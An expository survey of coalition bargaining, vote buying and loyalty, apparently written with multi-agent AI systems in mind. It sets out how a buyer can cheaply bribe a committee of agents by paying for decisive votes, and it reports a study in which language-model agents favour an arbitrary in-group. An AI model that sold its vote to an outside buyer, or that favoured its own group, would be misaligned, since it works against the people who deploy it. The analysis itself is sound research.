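These numbers are consistent with the expectation in step 1. Before chance picks a proposer, each agent has a one-third chance of getting 66⅔ points and a one-third chance of getting 33⅓, for an average of 33⅓. The endless counter-offers of the three-agent job don't arise, because the first deal to pass is final. In a group of five, the proposer would offer two agents 20 points each for their votes and keep 60.

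People are much less ruthless than this. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), students played three-person games with up to three rounds of offers. When nobody knew who would propose next, the first proposer should in theory have kept 67% of the prize. Among experienced players, first proposers whose offers passed kept only 41% on average. About 64% of first offers included all three players, and 36% tried to form a minimal winning coalition.

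Generosity doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a one-round game, where players knew exactly what each would get if the offer failed, 86% of offers by Caltech students bought a single vote, always the cheaper one. Voters in that game gave no measurable weight to equality, but they did in longer games, where it was harder to work out how strong their own position was.

Proposers had good reason to adapt. In a three-round game where the players knew the next proposer in advance, the first proposer can in theory take everything. But given how students at the University of California, Irvine actually voted, a proposer did best by keeping only about 51%. An agent that calculated the theoretical answer correctly, and assumed that everyone else had too, would have earned less than one that offered a single partner an even split.

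Offers are not always equal, though. In an earlier experiment, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that players moved towards minimal winning coalitions when members could accept or reject an offer but not amend it.

Even in theory, this kind of bargaining doesn't always have a single answer. Evdokimov's *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (November 2026) examines agents whose strategies don't depend on past offers. Their expected payoffs are unique if the prize is fixed and a set number of votes wins it, but may not be if the size of the prize depends on who joins.

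In one of Evdokimov's examples, rescaled here, B and C can earn 100 points together, but any coalition that includes A earns only 40. Points lose a tenth of their value each round, and each agent is equally likely to propose. Three outcomes are possible, including these two:

- A never makes an offer when its turn comes. B and C then each expect about 43 points, which is more than the 40 that A's coalition could earn, so A is right not to bother.
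- A always makes an offer. B and C then each expect only about 35 points, so A can pay one of them that much and keep about 5.

In the remaining outcome, A makes an offer a third of the time. The rules and the agents' abilities are the same in all three outcomes, and the agents' expectations of one another determine which one occurs.

Evdokimov proves that the expected payments are unique under two conditions. Every proposer must strictly prefer making a deal to passing, and the agents must be substitutes, meaning that a rise in the payment one partner requires never gives a proposer a reason to drop a different partner. The first condition alone is enough for three agents under simple majority rule, but not in general. A second example has three outcomes even though nobody ever passes and every extra member makes the prize larger.

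### Scoring by rank

Under rank scoring, an agent is rewarded for its place in the final order. A deal that adds 10 points to every agent's total benefits none of them, because the order stays the same. An agent therefore gains from a partner only if the partner helps it move up or avoid falling.

A similar problem has long divided players of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in private and may break any promise. In *Objectives Other Than Winning*, the game's designer, Calhamer, describes a dispute over what players should aim for when they have little hope of winning. The "Win Only" school thinks they should try for a draw, while the "Strong Second" school wants to give credit for other results too, such as finishing second.

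The scoring rule can reverse an agent's allegiance. Suppose four agents are playing for 100 points, one of them is about to win, and B is in second place. If first to fourth place earn 60, 30, 10 and 0 points, and a draw gives everyone 25, B does better by helping the leader win than by joining the others to stop it. If the winner gets all 100 points and they are split only in a draw, second place earns nothing, so B should join the others.

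*Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series about *Diplomacy*, describes the second rule as draw-size scoring. A winner takes all the points, and if the game is drawn, the players in the draw share them equally. This is equal splitting again, so it also favours small groups. Each player gets half the points in a two-way draw but a quarter in a four-way draw, which gives allies a motive to eliminate weaker players before agreeing to a draw. *Tournament Scoring* criticises the dull games that result when players keep their alliances together to reach a small draw.

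Other systems reward the amount of territory a player holds. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player's points depend on the square of the number of supply centres it controls. Going from 10 centres to 11 adds 21 to the square, while going from 1 to 2 adds only 3. A player writing in *Moderate scoring systems* reports that, as a result, strong players fight over centres that don't help them win, and players with one or two centres have almost no reason, in points, to keep trying. These are players' impressions, and nobody in these discussions ran a controlled comparison.

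### A single winner

If only one agent can win and nothing enforces promises, the members of any alliance can expect it to end. Suppose A and B have allied against C. Once C is gone, neither can gain anything by helping the other. If whoever attacks first usually wins, each wants to attack just before C falls. Each can foresee that the other will want this, and so wants to attack one turn earlier.

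The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the break moves earlier, but not necessarily to the first turn. The alliance should hold as long as C could beat whichever of A and B survived a fight between them, and break as soon as one of them could beat C alone.

An alliance can be worth joining even if neither member expects it to last. Suppose that if A and B stay apart, C wins 80% of the time and each of them wins 10%. If they remove C together and then fight each other on equal terms, each wins half the time. The alliance may last longer if they can't tell exactly when C has become harmless, because an ally that attacks the other too early lets C win.

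In some games, players must eventually break their agreements to win. One is *So Long Sucker*, a board game that Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented in 1950. Its four players start with seven chips each and try to capture all the others. They have to make agreements to get anywhere, but nothing enforces those agreements.

Coalitions have better prospects if several survivors can share the prize. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) analyses a contest in which any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors share the prize in proportion to their power, nobody can make binding promises, and eliminated agents never return. A pair is almost never safe, because the stronger member can remove the weaker one and take everything.

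Yet three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can form a stable coalition, because no two of them would be stable as a pair. The agents with 3 and 4 could together eliminate the agent with 5, but the agent with 4 could then eliminate the agent with 3, so the agent with 3 refuses. In every other pair, the weaker agent refuses for the same reason. The coalition of three is larger than Riker's principle allows, since the agents with 3 and 4 have enough power to win without the agent with 5.

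Greater strength can be a disadvantage. If there is a fourth agent with a power of 10, more than any two of the others have together, any trio that included it would end with that agent alone, so none of the others will join it. The other three have a combined power of 12, and they eliminate it. If the four powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10 instead, the three strongest agents eliminate the weakest. They can trust one another because 4 and 7 together exceed 10. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an agent may want to give up some of its power so that others will accept it as a partner.

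## What does it cost to outbid a rival for other agents' support?

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer could buy a vote for a third of the prize because nobody was bidding against it. A rival buyer raises the price and changes how many agents are worth paying.

Suppose five agents decide something by majority vote, and two outside recruiters want opposite results. The agents don't care about the result, so each votes for whichever recruiter offers it more, or for the first recruiter if the offers are equal. The first recruiter makes its offers, and the rival sees them and can then spend up to 6 points on winning the vote. Each recruiter pays only the agents that vote its way.

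Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, analysed contests like this, in which the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition. Three votes are enough to win, so paying a fourth or fifth agent looks like waste. In fact it saves money:

| Agents paid | Agents the rival must win back | Lowest safe payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
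| 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The rival also needs three votes. If the first recruiter pays only three agents, the rival can win the other two for almost nothing and offer all 6 of its points to a third, so the recruiter must offer each of its three agents 6. If the recruiter pays four agents, the rival must win back two of them with the same 6 points, so offers of 3 each are enough to stop it. If the recruiter pays all five, the rival must win back three, and offers of 2 each are enough.

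More generally, suppose a majority is k votes in a group with an odd number of agents, the recruiter pays m of them, and the rival can spend W. The rival must win back m − k + 1 agents to break the majority, so the recruiter's total cost is m × W / (m − k + 1).

The recruiter also has to give each agent the same amount. If it split the same 10 points as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the rival could win over the three agents with the smallest shares for a little over 4 points in total.

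Bidding last is a big advantage. The first recruiter needs 10 points to hold off a rival with 6, and in a very large group it would need almost 12. If winning is worth only 9 points to the first recruiter, its best choice is to offer nothing, and the rival wins by offering almost nothing. If winning is worth more than 10, the first recruiter offers the 10 and the rival doesn't bid.

Paying extra agents no longer lowers the total cost when they dislike what the recruiter wants. Suppose each agent prefers the rival's side and needs 10 points to become indifferent. Three agents then cost 16 each, or 48 in total, while four cost 52 and five cost 60. Groseclose and Snyder still expected minimal winning coalitions to be rare. Banks (2000) showed in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* that one of their conditions for such coalitions was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted this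 in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* and repaired the condition by assuming that the winner leaves some members of its coalition unpaid.

### How well people play it

In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) had 82 students play the recruiters in a version with seven voters. The voters were simple programs that chose whichever option paid them more. Winning was worth 300 points to the first bidder, and the theory predicts that it always wins in these four scenarios.

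| Rival's prize | Each voter's bias towards the rival | Voters paid: theory / actual | Points offered: theory / actual | First bidder won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 / 5.6 | 25 / 69 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 / 4.9 | 128 / 149 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 / 6.3 | 109 / 126 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 / 3.8 | 238 / 141 | 49% |

People did buy more than a bare majority, and they bought fewer votes when the voters were biased against them. But the exact predictions were inaccurate. In the first row, people spent nearly three times what they needed to and still lost a fifth of the time. In the last row, where winning was expensive but still worthwhile, about a third of first bidders offered nothing.

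At least 85% of the winning-size offers that Fehrler and Schneider checked in these scenarios were level, as the theory predicts. But when some voters leaned towards the first bidder and others against, so that level protection required unequal payments, only about a third of offers were level. Some players were probably offering everyone the same amount because it was easy, rather than for the reason the theory gives.

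### Paying only for a decisive vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how a buyer with no rival can buy a whole committee for almost nothing, far less than it would cost to pay for votes one at a time.

Take five agents that each lose 10 points if a proposal passes. The buyer promises every agent 0.01 points for a "yes" vote, plus 10 more if that vote turns out to be decisive, meaning that the proposal would have failed without it. Each agent then faces these payoffs:

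| "Yes" votes among the other four | Payoff from voting "yes" | Payoff from voting "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | −9.99 | −10 |

The proposal fails in the top row and passes in the bottom row whatever the agent does, so the agent gains 0.01 points by voting "yes". In the middle row its vote is decisive, but the extra 10 points cover its loss. Voting "yes" is therefore better in every case. When all five agents vote "yes", no single vote is decisive, so the buyer owes 0.05 points in total, while the agents lose 50.

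Talking beforehand doesn't help them. If all five agree to refuse, each still gains by breaking the agreement.

A plain offer for each "yes" vote would have cost the buyer 30 points, because it would have to compensate three agents in full. A single agent with sole power to decide would have charged 10. The committee is therefore cheaper to bribe than one member deciding alone, and a buyer that gains only 1 point from the proposal can still get it passed.

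The trick depends on several conditions:

- The buyer can see how each agent voted. If it sees only the result, the price goes back to 30.
- The agents believe the promise. If exactly three of them voted "yes", the buyer would owe slightly over 30 points, so they must think it could and would pay.
- No rival makes a counter-offer. If a rival offered 1 point for each "no" vote, an agent whose vote made no difference would take that over 0.01.
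- The proposal can pass without everyone's support. Under unanimity every "yes" is decisive, and the buyer has to pay 50.
- The agents can't sign binding contracts with one another, such as one that fines anybody who votes "yes".
- The agents care about the result and not about how they themselves vote. If casting a "yes" vote cost each agent 2 points in itself, the buyer would have to pay about 10.

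The condition about rivals seems the weakest, because influence this cheap should attract other buyers. Dal Bó agrees that the price rises above zero once several buyers bid, but argues that it can stay at zero if entering the contest costs a rival even a little.

Dal Bó also considers letting the agents vote first, in secret, on whether to require unanimity. This prevents the buyer from getting their votes for nothing, but it may protect them only a little. If all five agents must approve the unanimity rule, the buyer only has to compensate one agent for blocking it, at a cost of 10. If any one agent can impose the rule, the buyer must pay 50, but every agent then has a veto over everything the group does.

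Even with plain offers, a buyer can exploit an agent's doubt about whether its vote matters. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* considers three voters who know their own losses but not each other's. A voter accepts if the payment exceeds its loss multiplied by the chance that its vote is decisive. When losses are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the paper's equations imply that for any payment above about 3 points per voter, the only equilibrium is for all three to accept. The buyer then spends about 9 points in total, compared with 20 to guarantee two votes by covering the largest possible losses.

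### Bidding for several agents at once

Two rival recruiters must sometimes commit to their offers before seeing each other's. The contest then resembles a Colonel Blotto game, which *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) traces to the mathematician Émile Borel. Two players each divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. A player's payoff is the share of battlefields it wins.

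Suppose two recruiters each have 6 points to divide among three agents, and each agent joins the higher bidder. An even split of 2, 2 and 2 loses two agents to 3, 3 and 0. That split loses two agents to 4, 0 and 2, which in turn loses two to 0, 3 and 3. No fixed split is safe, because a rival that knew it could give up on the agent with the highest offer and narrowly outbid the recruiter for the other two. Each recruiter therefore has to choose its split at random, and the hard part is finding the right probabilities. Roberson's *The Colonel Blotto game* works out how much each player should tend to send to a single battlefield, which here corresponds to an agent. When budgets differ, the weaker side tends to concentrate on a few targets and the stronger side to spread out.

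In a Blotto game, the losers use up their forces too. This fits a recruiter that uses computing time trying to win over an agent, because that time is gone whether or not the agent joins. It fits a promised side payment less well, because the recruiter keeps the money if the agent declines.

Fehrler and Schneider examined simultaneous offers that are payable only on success. For a small game with three nearly indifferent voters and a rival whose prize was 2, they computed that the stronger bidder should offer about 2.25 points on average and win at least 96% of the time. If the rival bids last, the stronger bidder should have to pay 5. Simultaneous bidding therefore halves the price in theory, but the students offered about 6.5 points in both versions.

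### One agent with several paymasters

An agent may also work for both rivals, at different times or on different parts of a job. Economists call this common agency. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), each paymaster offers a menu that lists a payment for each action the agent might take, and the agent picks the action with the highest total payment.

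One of Bernheim and Whinston's examples has two bidders and an object in two pieces. Relabelled as an agent's working day, the values are:

| The agent works for a paymaster | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| In the morning only | 6 | 5 |
| In the afternoon only | 5 | 6 |
| All day | 8 | 7 |

The best arrangement is for the agent to work for A in the morning and B in the afternoon, which is worth 12 in total. But the bidding may not produce this arrangement. If A and B each offer 7 for the whole day and nothing for half of it, the agent works all day for A, which is worth only 8. Neither paymaster can fix this alone. Because B has offered nothing for just the afternoon, A would have to offer more than 7 for the morning, which is worth only 6 to A.

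Bernheim and Whinston argue for a different kind of bidding, in which the differences between a paymaster's offers match the differences in what the options are worth to it. A offers 3 for the day and 1 for the morning, so it gains 5 either way. B offers 3 for the day, 2 for the afternoon and 1 for the morning, and gains 4 whichever it gets. The agent can earn 3 by splitting the day, as much as from any other choice, and in equilibrium it does so. They proved that such "truthful" equilibria always produce the action with the highest total value. These are also essentially the only equilibria that remain stable when paymasters can talk and agree to change their offers together.

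The agent earns 3 from the efficient arrangement and 7 when both paymasters insist on the whole day, so it has no reason to welcome the efficient one. In the truthful equilibrium, the agent's pay rises with the conflict between the paymasters, and if they are only dividing something of fixed value, the agent gets all of that value. A paymaster's influence also depends on how much it must give up to reward the agent. If A can give the agent something worth 2 points by giving up 1, A's preferences count double in the agent's choice.

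### Side payments among the agents themselves

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that agents can fail to bargain their way to the best joint result even when they can pay one another freely, their contracts are binding, they have full information, and contracting costs nothing.

In the main example, A and B can each contribute one unit to a shared project at a cost of 5 points. The first unit is worth 4 points to each agent, and the second is worth 3 more. Before choosing, each agent can make a binding offer to pay the other an amount that depends on what they both do. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

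| Who contributes | No offers | Each offers 2 for the other's contribution | B's offer stands, but A offers 1.1 for every contribution, including its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only A | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only B | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without offers, neither agent contributes. When each offers the other 2, neither can gain by refusing to contribute, and they get the best total of 4. But A can do better by promising to pay B even when A itself contributes. If A contributed, it would then hand back more than half of the reward it gets from B, so the promise commits A to contributing nothing. B then contributes for a gain of 0.1, A collects 2.9, and the total falls to 3.

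Either agent could get almost 3 points if it were the only one making offers, so neither will accept less. Together they want 6, but the project can give them only 4. If contributing together gave each of them 3, with 4 and 0 when only one contributes and 1 each when neither does, the agents could sustain the efficient result. Side payments can even make the outcome worse. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, the agents would have reached the best outcome if nobody had been able to make offers.

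Promises are harder to undo when there are three or more agents. Suppose A promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if A fails to contribute. With only two agents, B can cancel this by promising M back. With three, B would have to return 2M after receiving only M. Three or more agents can therefore support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game, but this includes all the original equilibria, even the bad ones. Two agents can get the same benefit by adding a third party with no stake in the game to hold a deposit. The advantage may disappear if groups of agents can make joint offers.

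### What carries over to programs

The arithmetic of supermajorities depends only on voters taking the better offer, which programs can do more reliably than people. But the bidding errors in Fehrler and Schneider's experiment were made by people, so programs may not make the same ones.

Software could make Dal Bó's scheme more practical. Dal Bó thought such intricate offers might be hard to communicate quickly and safely. An escrow program could hold the 30-odd points, read the votes and pay according to the rule, so the agents could trust the promise. Without escrow, they would have good reason to doubt it, because many unenforced payments failed to arrive in the tests by Wyse and colleagues.

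The operator usually decides whether votes are visible. Logs that record each agent's choice are useful for oversight, but a buyer who can read them can pay for decisive votes. A language model trained to be reluctant to sell its vote would resemble Dal Bó's voter who loses something by the act of voting "yes", and the buyer would have to pay more. If one of five agents could never be bought, requiring four votes would make each of the other four decisive, so the buyer would have to compensate them all.

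The theory fits copies of one agent least well, because Dal Bó's voter treats the other votes as fixed when it decides. Five copies that receive the same offer will tend to vote alike, so they are choosing between five "yes" votes, with a payoff of −9.99 each, and five "no" votes, with a payoff of 0. A copy that took this into account would refuse the offer, but one that reasoned like Dal Bó's voter would accept, and so would the other four. A buyer could also send the copies different offers, so that they no longer face the same decision.

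Copying also endangers bidders. Blotto strategies work only if the rival can't predict them, and a rival with a copy of the recruiter's program could run it to see how it tends to bid. The recruiter would need a source of randomness that the copy doesn't share.

Jackson and Wilkie's result gives reason to doubt that automatic contracts will solve everything. Enforced contracts raised joint scores in the experiments by Wyse and colleagues, but those agents negotiated a contract together. The problem in Jackson and Wilkie's model comes from offers that one agent can make alone. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that agents could protect a joint agreement by having it rule out any further contracts between them.

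## What keeps an agent loyal when a rival offers more?

Most recruiters in these contests could win an agent over by offering slightly more than their rival. They would have to offer more to recruit an agent that turns down some better offers. The simplest way to build such an agent is to make it value its partners' payoffs as well as its own.

Suppose an agent gives a weight of w to its partners' average payoff and 1 − w to its own. Leaving would gain it b points and cost its partners L points each on average. It stays when w × L is greater than (1 − w) × b, which is the same as:

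w > b / (b + L)

Suppose an agent would gain b = 10 by leaving and its partners would lose L = 5. The threshold is then 2/3, so the agent stays only if it gives its partners more than twice the weight it gives itself.

A smaller weight is enough in the three-agent job. B gets 50 points from its deal with A, and A gets nothing if B leaves.

| C's offer to B | B's gain | A's loss | B stays if w is above |
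|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 1/6 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1/2 |

If B's weight is above 1/2, C can't win B over even by offering everything the job earns. At a weight of 2/3, B would want more than 150 points, so C would need over 50 from another source.

The threshold also depends on how much the partners need the agent. If they would lose nothing when it left, L is 0 and any gain is enough to make it leave, unless it gives its own payoff no weight. Group size matters too, because L is the partners' average loss. Suppose the partners would lose 50 points in total and the rival offers the agent 10 extra. With one partner, L is 50 and the threshold is 1/6, but with ten partners, L falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 2/3. If the agent counted its partners' total payoff instead of the average, the threshold would be 1/6 in both cases.

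Bullinger and Kober, in *Loyalty in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, list versions of weights like these going back to 1986. In one version, Apt and Schäfer looked for the lowest weight on the joint payoff at which some equilibrium also maximizes that payoff.

### Loyalty to a team or to everyone

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divide the weight three ways. An agent's credo consists of three numbers that add up to 1: ψ for its own reward, φ for its team's average and ω for the average over all agents. The agent learns from the combined reward:

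R = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × overall average

An agent's loyalty depends heavily on whether the unselfish part of its credo goes to its team or to everyone. Suppose B's team is A and B, and C offers B 60 points. If B accepts, its own reward rises by 10 and the average for A and B falls from 50 to 30. B therefore stays if 20φ is greater than 10ψ, where φ is the weight it puts on its team's reward and ψ the weight on its own. A credo of 0.2 for itself and 0.8 for its team keeps B loyal. If the 0.8 is for everyone instead, B leaves, because the job still earns 100 and the overall average doesn't change.

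Radke and colleagues studied how well agents worked under different credos, giving every agent in a run the same one. Their agents could not change teams, so the study did not test how they would respond to a rival's offer.

Their simpler environment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent can give up some reward to give its counterpart a larger one. The 25 agents were split into five teams of five and could see which team their counterpart belonged to. Entirely selfish agents quickly learned never to cooperate. Agents devoted entirely to their team learned to cooperate with teammates. In the setting with random pairing and the smallest sacrifice, almost all of them cooperated with outsiders too, even though refusing outsiders would have earned their team more in any single round. Radke and colleagues suspect that rewarding experiences with teammates taught the agents a general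 habit of cooperating. However, fully team-devoted agents learned to cooperate in only five of the nine combinations of sacrifice and pairing.

The other environment, Cleanup, had six agents in three teams of two. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if some agents clean a river, which earns nothing. Radke and colleagues ran each of 21 credos eight times. The table gives the average reward per agent per episode, where they report it, and the behaviour in a typical run.

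| Own / team / everyone | Reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | Lowest of all | Too little cleaning |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two clean full-time |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | Among the top five | Two clean, four pick |

Full devotion to the team was thus one of the five best credos, all of which earned at least 30% more than full devotion to everyone, but Radke and colleagues don't show that it was the best. The highest figure they report came from agents that gave their teams no special weight. B would have left A under that credo, so a credo that makes agents productive may do little to keep them from changing sides.

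When agents shared all their rewards equally with everyone, they did badly because too many of them cleaned. Cleaners received the same share of every apple as pickers, so they had little reason to start picking. Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, add that when six agents share everything, each gets a sixth of a point for any apple, no matter who picks it, so an agent learns little from picking one itself.

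Radke and Tilbury let each agent adjust the weights in its own credo, in steps of 0.2, based on its recent reward. In preliminary tests in Cleanup, agents that started with a poor credo moved to a better one. This helps a designer who doesn't know the best weights, but it could weaken loyalty, because an agent may learn to lower the weight that makes it turn down a rival's offer.

### Judging a coalition by its worst-off member

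In Bullinger and Kober's hedonic games, an agent is loyal to every member of its coalition with whom it would rather form a pair than be alone. The agent then values the coalition at the lowest value that it or any of those members gives the coalition, so this definition of loyalty needs no weights.

This can end the cycle of preferences in Aziz and Savani's example, where A prefers B as a partner, B prefers C, and C prefers A. Suppose a favourite partner is worth 2, the other partner 1, and being alone 0. In every pair, only one agent has its favourite partner, so both members now value the pair at 1. B no longer gains by leaving A for C, and whichever pair forms first is core-stable.

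Loyalty can also extend to partners' partners and beyond if agents repeat the calculation using their partners' new values. After enough rounds, all the agents connected by loyalty within a coalition value it equally, at the level of the worst-off among them. Bullinger and Kober prove that a core-stable grouping then always exists if loyalty is mutual and agents outside an agent's network of loyalty can't make its coalition more attractive. The reason is the same as in Farrell and Scotchmer's proof for equal splitting, where all the members of a group also value it equally.

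No fixed number of rounds guarantees a core-stable grouping. For any such number, Bullinger and Kober construct a game whose core is still empty. Their example for a single round has 15 agents. Finding a core-stable grouping can be NP-hard even when one exists, but it is easy if agents' regard for each other is symmetric and they value a coalition by their average regard for its other members.

Altruistic hedonic games, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, are the most similar to this model. Their agents also consider their friends' satisfaction, but usually by averaging it. Depending on the version of the game, an agent can put its own satisfaction before or after its friends'. Suppose an agent values its coalition at 9, and its three friends in the coalition value it at 9, 9 and 1. The average of these four values is 7 and the minimum is 1. If a rival coalition would be worth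 5 to each of its members, an agent that uses the minimum would want to leave, while one that uses the average would stay.

Under Bullinger and Kober's rule, an agent judging a coalition counts only that coalition's members, so the rule doesn't protect a partner who is left behind. This makes their version of loyalty closer to solidarity with whoever is in the agent's coalition. If A and B both value their pair at 4, and B and C would both value theirs at 5, a loyal B leaves A even if A ends up with nothing. Under the weighted rule, B's gain b is 1 and A's loss L is 4, so any weight above 1/5 would have kept B with A.

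### Turning loyalty into a prompt

Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, treat loyalty as a remedy for the weak effort that equal sharing encourages in a team. A member's loyalty, θ, runs from 0 to 1 and has two effects:

- The member adds 0.8 × θ of its teammates' total payoff to its own.
- Its own effort feels cheaper by a fraction of 0.3 × θ.

With the default settings of 0.8 and 0.3, a member with a loyalty of 0.9 counts each point its teammates earn as 0.72 of a point and treats its own effort as 27% less of a burden.

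Some of the numbers in the model are wrong. In the main illustration, six members with no loyalty put in an effort of about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 10. Solving the equations with the stated values gives about 10.9, which is above the maximum, so even members with no loyalty would work as hard as they could. Similarly, the predictions for a team of five language-model agents start from an effort of 1.82 without loyalty, but the equations give about 40.

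Yu and Pant also tested the model with 3,125 combinations of settings and found that effort was typically 15 times higher at a loyalty of 0.9 than at 0.1. This result shows the behavior of equations that were written to make loyalty increase effort. In a case study of the Apache web server project, the model scored 60 out of 60 for matching the project's history. But Yu and Pant estimated the loyalty values from accounts of that history, and most of the points were for matching broad patterns across four periods.

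For language-model agents, they suggest setting loyalty through the prompt. For a loyalty of about 0.9, their example prompt tells the agent that its reward is 0.3 times its own task score plus 0.7 times a "team success score". They don't define that score, and whether the agent stays can depend on the definition. In a team of five, for example, leaving might gain the agent 10 points and cost each of the other four 5 points.

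| If the team score is | Weight on a teammate's point, relative to its own | Loyalty this implies | Change in reward from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all five scores | 0.70 | 0.88 | −4 |
| The average of all five scores | 0.32 | 0.40 | +1.6 |

When the sum is used, the prompt closely matches the intended loyalty and the agent should stay. Replacing the sum with the average gives less than half the intended loyalty, and the agent should leave.

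The other suggestions fit no better. In the prompt for a loyalty of about 0.2, the agent reads only that its performance depends on its own deliverables, which, taken literally, describes a loyalty of 0. Yu and Pant also propose making effort less burdensome for loyal agents by giving them more tokens, the units of text a model processes. A larger budget lets an agent do more work, but it doesn't make any of that work less burdensome.

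Describing a reward in a prompt also doesn't create one. A model that has finished training gains nothing from a higher score, so the description works only if the model acts as though it does. The high-loyalty prompt also includes direct instructions to share results and help others, which might have more effect than the formula. Yu and Pant didn't test any of this on a language model. Their model also leaves out outside pay, so it has no rival offers to test loyalty.

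### Favouritism without a reward

People often favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary and they gain nothing from it. *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do the same. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon, both invented names. On each of 500 turns, the program paired an agent with another at random, and the first agent could compliment the second, cooperate, reply neutrally, gossip about a third agent, criticise, or offer an alliance.

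Every agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. Compliments, cooperation and alliance offers raised trust on both sides. Lee ran six models, 20 times each, under three conditions: with labels hidden, with labels visible, and with labels visible but only two acts of cooperation or alliance offers every ten turns. The table shows how much more the agents trusted their own group than the other.

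| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Visible, cooperation limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Once they could see the labels, all six models favoured their own group by being friendlier to it rather than more hostile to the other. Llama complimented its own group about 12 percentage points more often, and Qwen3 gave neutral replies to the other group about 30 points more often. Criticism and gossip didn't increase in any model, so a count of each type of action would not have revealed the bias.

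The size of the trust gaps is partly due to the simulation's rules. Small differences in behaviour built up over hundreds of turns, and each agent saw its current trust scores before acting. Limiting cooperation didn't widen the gap in any model, although competition for resources is known to increase hostility between groups of people.

In a separate set of runs, Lee told the agents that sticking together could give their group an advantage. Llama, Mistral and Gemma then showed almost no favouritism, because they complimented nearly everyone. Under the original neutral instructions, one Qwen3 agent explained a neutral reply by describing the two groups as rivals, although nobody had told it they were.

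These results show a preference for a label, but we don't know whether that preference would survive a better offer. The agents earned nothing, could not change groups, and received no offers from a rival. To test loyalty, a researcher could offer a Kappa agent points to become a Tilon and raise the offer until it accepted. A single point might be enough. The agents might not even need a reward, since they knew their group only from a line in the prompt, and an agent whose line changed might favour its new group at once. Lee tested only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and notes that more intensive training could change the behaviour.

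### Loyalty to a shared past

An experiment with people comes closer to measuring loyalty, because staying loyal cost them money. Foucart and Tan (2023), in *A Test of Loyalty*, recruited 160 people for sessions at a textile factory in Lahore, Pakistan. Each person played one of two games, with these payoffs in rupees:

| Outcome | Decider | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 40 | 40 |
| They cooperate, and the decider keeps the money | 100 | 20 |
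| They cooperate, and the decider pays some back | 80 | 60 |

The decider gains 20 rupees by keeping the money, and the partner loses 40. By the threshold formula, a decider pays some back if its weight on the partner's payoff is above 1/3.

The payoffs are the same in both games, so players would behave the same way in each if their behaviour depended only on that weight. The games differ in how the players come to cooperate. In the trust game, the partner takes a risk by sending money to the decider, who has done nothing yet. In the other game, which Foucart and Tan modelled on the rotating savings clubs common in Pakistan, both players first choose to pay into a shared pot. Chance then picks which of them becomes the decider.

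In the trust game, a wish to repay kindness should make players return more money, because their partner was kind to take the risk of sending some. A wish not to disappoint should do the same, because sending money shows that the partner expects some back. Loyalty, which Foucart and Tan define as a reluctance to betray cooperation that both players have already joined, should have the opposite effect.

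Players paid back more often in the savings game. The difference was clear when the partner came from the group of ten that the player had chosen to sit with (p = 0.001), but only weakly significant when the partner came from another group (p < 0.1). The comparison is slightly uneven because it includes all 79 trust-game players but only those savings-game players who had chosen to pay into the pot (63 of 80 for partners in the same group). Those 63 may have been more cooperative to begin with, so Foucart and Tan also planned a comparison with only the trust-game players who had chosen to send money.

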